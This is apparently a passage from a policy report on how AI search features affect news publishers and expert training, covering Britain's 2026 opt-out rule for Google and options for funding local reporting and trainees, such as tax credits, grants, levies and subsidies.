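Until 2026, a site that wanted to stay in Google's ordinary results had no simple way to keep its work out of AI Overviews. It could limit the text that Google displayed from its pages, but that also made its ordinary listings less informative.

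Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) changed this on 3 June 2026. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from retrieval for AI answers, inside and outside search. Google may not lower a site's ordinary search ranking for opting out. It must also clearly attribute the sources it uses and tell publishers how often people see and click their links in AI features.

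The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) gives 3 December 2026 as the main deadline, with three more months for Google to let publishers withhold single pages. Page-level control matters for newspapers because an editor could keep an investigation out of AI answers while leaving match reports in, and so lose fewer links than by withholding the whole site.

The rule doesn't require Google to remove material that its models have already learned, and Google may still use withheld articles that turn up in open datasets. Publishers can't accept AI Overviews while refusing AI Mode, because the CMA thought separate controls would add too much complexity. Many publishers had also asked the CMA to make Google use a separate crawler for AI, but it declined because it judged that the new controls could work as well at a lower cost.

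The CMA has not set payment terms. Some publishers told it that AI Overviews are so prominent that they would feel unable to opt out, and asked it to speed up its work on fair payment. The CMA replied that the opt-out should strengthen their bargaining position and that it would bring forward further measures if needed. Google must report on compliance every six months in the first year, and the CMA plans to track how many publishers use the controls and whether Google signs more deals.

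Google plans to offer the opt-out controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). But sites that opt out get no visits from the AI features (InternetUA, 2026, *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google*). At an industry event in October, some publishers said they wanted to see click data before trying the controls (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). Google released that data on 1 December, so it is too early to know how many publishers will opt out.

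The European Commission opened a competition investigation in 2025 over concerns that publishers could not keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos for training. The new controls may address the first concern without getting publishers paid.

### What happened to publishers that blocked crawlers

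About three-quarters of the 30 large news publishers in Zhao and Berman's study used robots.txt to block AI crawlers at some point, mostly from mid-2023. In the six weeks after a publisher blocked the crawlers, its visits fell by about 7% relative to publishers that had not yet blocked them or never did. If half of a site's revenue is proportional to its visits, that drop would cost it 3.5% of revenue, a larger share than the Times reportedly earns from Amazon.

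This estimate, from April 2026, covers only the period before AI Overviews and replaces the much larger estimates in the 2025 draft. Data from one traffic tracker give a likely range of roughly 1% to 13%. Data from a panel that tracks people's browsing give a similar average, but the range includes zero.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned these publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. It is hard to see how that could cut visits by 7% within six weeks, when chatbots were sending publishers very few readers and most models had already learned from their old articles. The study does rule out some other explanations. Traffic was not already falling faster at the 24 publishers that blocked, and 19 of them changed nothing else in their robots.txt files at the time.

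The effect is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In a wider sample, it appears among the 50 largest news sites but not among those ranked 101st to 500th. Smaller sites may have less to lose by blocking chatbot crawlers, though estimates of their traffic are also less reliable. The study covers only those crawlers, so it can't show what happens to a site that leaves AI Overviews but stays in ordinary search.

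### Why refusing alone achieves little

Suppose ten similar news sites cover the same story. If the ratios from the click experiment hold, each gets 61 visits when Google shows no overview and 38 when it does. About 8% of those 38 visits, or 3, come from links inside the overview.

| Choice | Visits to each site that refuses | Visits to each site that stays |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stay | | 38 |
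| One refuses | 35 | 38 |
| Nine refuse | 35 | up to 65 |
| All ten refuse, and the overview disappears | 61 | |

A site that refuses alone loses its 3 visits from the overview and gains nothing, because the overview still appears and satisfies readers. If all ten refuse, each gains 23 visits. But the last site to stay might collect all 30 visits from the overview's links, more than it would get if everyone left, so an agreement among the ten would be hard to maintain. With only one source, the overview might be less detailed, which would send more readers to the other sites, but Google could also fill the gap with a press release or an article from abroad.

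Refusing gives a publisher more leverage when nobody else has the information. If the only paper covering a council withholds its reports, an answer engine can no longer tell residents about a cancelled waste contract. But Google loses little, because few people ask about any one council. Residents who rely on AI answers lose more, and the paper may not gain enough subscribers to offset that loss.

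In Peyronnet's model, the best publishers are also likely to leave first. Suppose the best publisher can earn $100 from search visits if the engine keeps nothing. If it leaves search, it can earn $60 from subscriptions and licences, minus a fixed cost of $20 for leaving. When the engine keeps 70% of the value, the publisher earns $30 by staying and $40 by leaving, so it leaves. A publisher whose work is worth half as much would earn $15 by staying and $10 by leaving, because it pays the same fixed cost, so it stays. In this example, no publisher leaves until the engine keeps more than 60%.

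Each publisher's choice makes sense, but the material left for AI systems gets worse. Peyronnet cites earlier research that fits this pattern, in which about a quarter of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the top million. Under Britain's rule, publishers should lose less by leaving than they do in the model, since they can keep their ordinary search visits. More of the best publishers may then leave, unless Google offers them something to stay.

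### Large archives and small newsrooms

| Remedy | Lost income replaced | Who gets the money | Main difficulty in enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private licence | Most of it for a few subscription papers | Owners of large or famous archives | The law on training is unsettled |
| Payment per crawl | Little unless crawlers return often | Sites with many pages | Disguised crawlers and stored copies |
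| Payment per citation | Depends on the size of the pool | Popular sites, including some that reword | The AI company counts the citations |
| Visitor-replacement royalty | All of it, if the value per visit is right | Sites that lost the most visits | Measuring visits that never happened |
| Bargaining law with payment per journalist | Depends on the sum agreed | Organisations that employ reporters | Platforms may remove news |
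| Opt-out | None directly | Nobody, unless refusal leads to a deal | Rivals stay in |

Publishers with large archives benefit most from private licences, because an AI company can get millions of articles through one contract. They also have the lawyers to sue and enough unusual material that an AI company would notice if they refused. A small newsroom has a better chance with a collective licence or a bargaining law, provided the money is distributed according to how many reporters each newsroom employs.

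Paying per journalist can give a local newsroom much more than paying per visit. The Local Journalist Index implies that the United States has about 26,500 full-time-equivalent local journalists. If AI companies paid $200 million a year into a fund divided equally among them, a paper with three reporters would receive about $22,600 a year, while a royalty of 2 cents a visit would pay the local site in the earlier example about $1,900. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a journalist, and a paper that depended on the fund might hesitate to investigate the companies paying into it.

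## Funding reporting and expert training directly

Paying publishers for what answer engines use would leave out much of the value of reporting. Suppose a reporter reveals that a town of 10,000 households is about to overpay by $300,000 for road repairs, and the council cancels the contract. Each household saves $30, whether or not anyone in it reads the article, while the newspaper might gain five subscribers. If officials expect a reporter at every meeting, they may never propose the bad contract, leaving no article to license or cite.

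Whoever pays for reporting or expert training gets only part of the benefit. An employer who trains a novice, for example, can't stop her from taking her skills to a rival. Governments and foundations could make up for this by funding reporters and trainees directly.

### Tax credits for reporters' wages

Canada has paid part of newsroom wages since 2019 through a refundable tax credit, which a publisher receives even if it owes no tax. The credit covers 35% of the first C$85,000 of each journalist's annual pay, or at most C$29,750. Geist (2026) reports that it cost roughly C$71 million in 2024 for just over 3,000 journalists, or about C$23,700 each. The money went to 140 companies, according to Cartt.ca (2026).

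The rate of Canada's journalism tax credit was due to fall to 25% after 2026. The federal budget proposed in November would keep it at 35% through 2028 and extend the credit to radio and television newsrooms. *Ottawa boosts journalism tax credit by $501M, extends eligibility to broadcasters* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that these changes would cost C$501 million over five years and C$85 million a year after that.

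No independent evaluation seems to have measured how many jobs the credit has saved. News Media Canada, the publishers' lobby, told Parliament that the credit and Google's payments under Canada's news law were bringing stability and new investment to many newsrooms. But Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a government briefing, acknowledges that traditional outlets, especially local ones, are closing faster than new ones open. Neither statement shows what would have happened without the money.

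The credit's value depends on how many of the 3,000 journalists would have lost their jobs without it. If publishers would have kept 2,700 of them anyway, the credit saved 300 jobs at about C$237,000 each. For the same C$71 million, the government could have paid the full salaries of about 835 reporters at C$85,000 each. The credit is therefore cheaper per job than paying salaries directly only if it saves more than about 28% of the jobs it covers.

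Researchers could test this when the credit reaches broadcasters by comparing newsroom jobs at broadcasters with those at outlets that already had the credit. They could also study the credit's increase from 25% to 35% in 2024. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Supporting Journalists and News Organizations* (2024) put the cost of that year's enhancements at C$104 million.

The largest employers get the largest share of the wage credit, while some of the smallest get nothing because an outlet must regularly employ at least two journalists who are independent of its owners. *A government that 'gets it'* (Scire, 2026) reports that an advisory board found this rule excludes "mom-and-pop" newsrooms. The credit also doesn't help places that have no newsroom left.

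Canada's Local Journalism Initiative is better aimed at such places because it helps small outlets hire reporters for underserved communities. It received C$20.8 million for 2026–27, according to The Wire Report's *Liberals quietly review all government funding programs for journalism* (2026). The new budget would make it permanent and give it C$134 million over four years, then C$41 million a year.

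Peter Menzies, a former newspaper publisher and broadcasting regulator, says that by expanding the credit, Canada is making a temporary fix permanent, like repairing a car with duct tape and then leaving the tape on (CANADALAND, 2026, *Is the Carney Government Saving Journalism, or Just the Corporations Behind It?*). Permanence isn't necessarily a fault, since the benefits to people who don't pay for news are permanent too. Paying large companies for journalists they would have employed anyway is harder to defend.

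Several American states have adopted smaller credits. Since 2025, Illinois has offered $5 million a year, with $15,000 for each existing journalist and more for each new post, which is enough for at most about 330 existing jobs. Illinois still lost more newspapers than any other state in Medill's latest count, perhaps because a credit doesn't help a retiring owner find a buyer.

California's tax credit for newsrooms will run from 2027 to 2031 and pay extra for new jobs, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bill strengthening local journalism* (2026). The bonus should direct more of the money to jobs that would not otherwise exist, as long as publishers can't earn it by firing staff and hiring replacements. Henry (2026), in *Gov. Newsom Approves Tax Credits for Newsrooms*, reports concerns about the law's cost and who qualifies.

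A tax credit with fixed rules gives politicians less influence than a grant they can refuse, but someone must still decide who counts as a journalist. *Consultations on Extending the Canadian Journalism Labour Tax Credit* (Government of Canada, 2026) explains that a publisher in Canada needs an official designation before it can claim the credit. Publishers can also come to depend heavily on the money. For a reporter earning C$60,000, her employer receives a credit of C$21,000 and about C$17,000 from Google, which together cover nearly two-thirds of her salary. She may have to report on both the government and Google.

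### Grants, foundations and public broadcasters

New Jersey tries to keep politicians from deciding who gets individual grants. A 2018 law created the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium, a nonprofit that gives state money to local news and information projects. Its board, which includes people appointed by public universities as well as by politicians, chooses the recipients. The legislature can still cut the total, which has been no more than a few million dollars a year. At a full cost of $100,000 per reporter, $3 million would pay for 30 reporters.

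Foundations can fund reporting without involving the government. Press Forward, a group of American funders, began in 2023 with pledges of more than $500 million over five years. That would pay about 1,000 reporters for five years if all of it went to reporters. In 2024 it gave 205 small newsrooms $100,000 each over two years, enough for about half a reporter per newsroom. A two-year grant can start a service but can't guarantee that it will continue, and newsrooms may choose subjects that appeal to funders.

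The Medill Local News Initiative links the recent growth in news startups to philanthropy, but most of these startups are in or near cities. Southern Illinois Source, an exception, launched in October 2026 with a $100,000 grant to the state's press foundation. Medill reports that the outlet will employ students and freelancers to cover a region where five neighbouring counties have almost no local journalism. Other outlets across the state can publish its stories. The project could also train new reporters, though students need an editor with time to correct their work.

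Public broadcasters already have reporters and transmitters in many places that newspapers have left. Nearly 300 American public radio stations and more than 100 public television stations produced local reporting in 2025, according to Medill. In nine counties, public radio was the only local source of news.

In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion of funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed most of its federal money to local stations. Congress had approved the funding two years in advance, partly to protect stations from political pressure, but it could still take the money back. President Trump had accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias. Stations with many wealthy listeners can replace some of the loss with donations, but a rural station that is the only local source of news has fewer potential donors.

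The BBC, which British households fund through a licence fee, pays local news companies to employ about 165 reporters to cover councils and other public bodies, and lets other outlets use their stories. Unlike a general wage credit, this money specifically funds coverage of meetings that would attract few readers online. The wider scheme costs up to £8 million a year, or about £48,000 per reporter.

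Governments also support newspapers by advertising in them. Rebuild Local News reports that Maryland's legislature has passed the first state law setting aside part of the government's advertising budget for local newsrooms. This needs little new money, but an official who controls the advertising could use it to punish newspapers that criticize the government, unless the law sets how agencies divide it.

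### A reporter in every news desert

A local reporter costs $100,000 a year, assuming a $60,000 salary and $40,000 for payroll taxes, insurance, editing and travel. California's state-funded fellowship programme for early-career reporters suggests this is realistic. It began with $25 million to place three yearly cohorts of about 40 reporters in newsrooms for two years each, or roughly $104,000 per reporter per year, including training and administration.

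Google's search revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $29 million an hour. Not all of this is profit, and it comes from all of search, but it gives a sense of scale.

| Aim | Reporters | Yearly cost | Google search revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reporter in each of the 238 news deserts | 238 | $23.8 million | 49 minutes |
| One more in each of the 1,524 counties with a single news source in 2025 | 1,524 | $152 million | About 5 hours |
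| As many reporters per person as in 2002 | About 109,000 more | $10.9 billion | About 16 days |

Putting one reporter in every news desert would cost about as much as Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times each year. That is cheap, but one person can't cover every council, school board and court in a county. Each reporter would also need an editor and somewhere to publish, which a regional service could provide.

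Lower borrowing costs alone would probably not cover the cost of a reporter. By the earlier estimate, losing a newspaper adds about $360,000 to the cost of an average ten-year bond issue. A reporter costs $1 million over ten years, so she would have to prevent that increase on nearly three such issues, and most rural counties borrow far less. The case for paying her therefore depends on benefits that are harder to price, such as less corruption, safer workplaces and better-informed voters.

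A funder could measure whether coverage improves. Rebuild Local News searched articles from the first three months of 2026 and found that 77% of counties had no education story naming a local community. An automated search probably misses some stories, but the funder could repeat it after hiring reporters and compare the results with those from similar counties where it hired none.

Unlike a royalty, a levy could raise the money without anyone having to count lost visits. A 1% tax on Google's worldwide search revenue would raise about $2.5 billion a year, over 100 times the cost of the 238 reporters. In 2024, the California Senate passed a bill to tax large technology companies on the value of users' data. It would have raised an estimated $500 million a year for local news, but lawmakers dropped it in favour of a smaller deal with Google.

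Companies may pass a levy on to advertisers, and foreign governments may retaliate. Canada abandoned its tax on large digital companies in 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States. A levy could also give newsrooms a financial interest in the growth of AI companies. That risk is smaller if the revenue goes into the general budget and a separate law sets the funding for reporting.

### Paying employers to train beginners

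Public money for training makes most sense where AI has made it unprofitable for an individual employer to train people, but training is still worthwhile for the profession. Suppose a law firm spends $90,000 on a trainee's pay and supervision, and her routine work brings in $80,000. Once trained, she is worth another $70,000 to whichever firm employs her, but she has a 50% chance of leaving.

| | Before AI | After AI takes over much of the routine work |
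|---|---|---|
| Income from the trainee's work | $80,000 | $45,000 |
| Net cost of training her | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Expected later gain to the firm | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Later gain to all firms together | $70,000 | $70,000 |

Before AI, the firm expects to gain $25,000 by training her. After AI, it expects to lose $10,000, although training her is still worth $25,000 to all firms together. A subsidy of a little over $10,000 would make the post worthwhile for the firm again. Firms whose trainees seldom leave would need less, and some would need none.

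A quota for junior posts could also create trainees, but it couldn't ensure that anyone taught them. Britain's apprenticeship levy shows how employers can redirect training money. Since 2017, large employers have paid 0.5% of their wage bill into accounts and can spend the money on apprenticeships. The number of new apprentices fell after the change, and a larger share of them were older workers on advanced courses. A scheme meant to protect beginners would need to exclude training for established managers.

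Medical residency is a much larger precedent. New American doctors must practise under supervision before they can work independently, and public programmes pay hospitals to train them. The federal government and the states spent more than $16 billion on this in 2015, or about $130,000 for each of roughly 125,000 residents. Some of that money covered the higher costs of treating patients in teaching hospitals rather than the training itself.

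Residency combines the subsidy with rules about what trainees must do. Surgical residents, for example, record their operations and must complete a minimum number of certain types. A similar rule could require trainee radiologists to read a set number of scans before seeing the AI's opinion. But subsidies like this can become outdated. In 1997, Congress limited how many posts Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, would support at each hospital, and those limits still largely reflect staffing in 1996.

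Law, medicine and accounting could adopt such requirements through their licensing systems. Journalism can't do so safely, because a government that licensed reporters could silence them. Voluntary paid fellowships, such as California's, are a better model for journalism.

Experienced workers may also need protected time to practice without AI, if it weakens their skills as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. Aviation has faced a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. In a hospital, a radiologist could read one scan in ten unaided, then look at the AI's findings before signing the report. If an unaided reading takes eight minutes instead of three, a radiologist who handles 50 scans a day would spend an extra 25 minutes. Patients would still benefit from the AI, and the hospital would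 learn whether the radiologist's accuracy was changing.

### What AI companies' payments to experts buy

Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. At that rate, it would pay them about $550 million a year.

Most of this money pays for expertise people already have, and it may even reduce training. A senior lawyer who earns $85 an hour grading AI answers in the evening might otherwise spend that time marking up a junior colleague's draft contract. But the income could help a doctoral student finish a degree, and good pay for expertise gives people another reason to acquire it.

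Companies could use some of their grading to train future graders. A trainee would grade an answer first, an expert would grade it separately, and they would discuss any disagreement. Suppose a company did this with a tenth of its grading, paid trainees $40 an hour, and paid the expert for an extra half-hour of discussion per hour of grading. Each hour of grading done this way would cost an extra $82.50, which would raise the company's total grading bill by about 10%. A rival could hire the graders it trained, so the company has the same reason to underinvest as the law firm.

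Public funders could support this kind of joint grading in fields where companies have little commercial interest, such as local government. They should judge the results by testing trainees without AI a year later, since hours of grading don't show whether anyone has become an expert.

### Paying for shared knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi recommend supporting open repositories, universities and professional standards bodies, which collect and check what people have learned. One country can do this without an international agreement, which a limit on the accuracy of AI advice would need. But they point out that countries can use one another's freely shared knowledge without contributing, so each may spend too little.

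They argue that strengthening these institutions helps no matter how much people cut their effort in response to AI. That makes funding them a relatively safe choice, though the argument doesn't establish which institutions are worth funding. Paying for servers would keep Stack Overflow's archive online but wouldn't persuade anyone to add to it. Paying people for their time may do more. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, for example, has paid for the maintenance of important open-source software since 2022. Payment could work less well on Wikipedia, where unpaid editors might resent paid ones.

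Kallel and El Louadi also suggest giving people free access to AI in return for data or corrections. This could bring some privately solved problems back into public view, but it would also reward plausible nonsense, so experts would have to check the contributions. Kallel and El Louadi also want regular measurements of how much people add to shared repositories, and how new and varied those additions are, to reveal a decline before it becomes severe.

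The audits of human information that Chan proposes could serve a similar purpose. An auditor could, for example, trace 1,000 randomly chosen factual claims from AI answers to their earliest sources. If 30% came from something a person had witnessed or learned in an interview, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 25% the next year would probably be a real change. Such an audit would miss facts that nobody had recorded, so the auditor could also send people to a random sample of council meetings and check whether answer engines could correctly answer questions about what had happened.

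Chan's compensation for "keystone" topics could support, for example, a page on a rare drug interaction. In a year, such a page might earn $6 from 300 visits at 2 cents each but cost $2,000 to keep up to date. A keystone payment could cover the remaining $1,994, and the page would be worth far more than its cost if it prevented one serious poisoning.

Somebody would have to choose which topics to fund, and organisations seeking the money would lobby for their own. Many subjects also look unimportant until an emergency, as coronavirus research did to most people before 2020. A fund could reserve part of its budget for obscure subjects chosen by specialists, or by lottery among qualified applicants, which would make the choice harder to influence.
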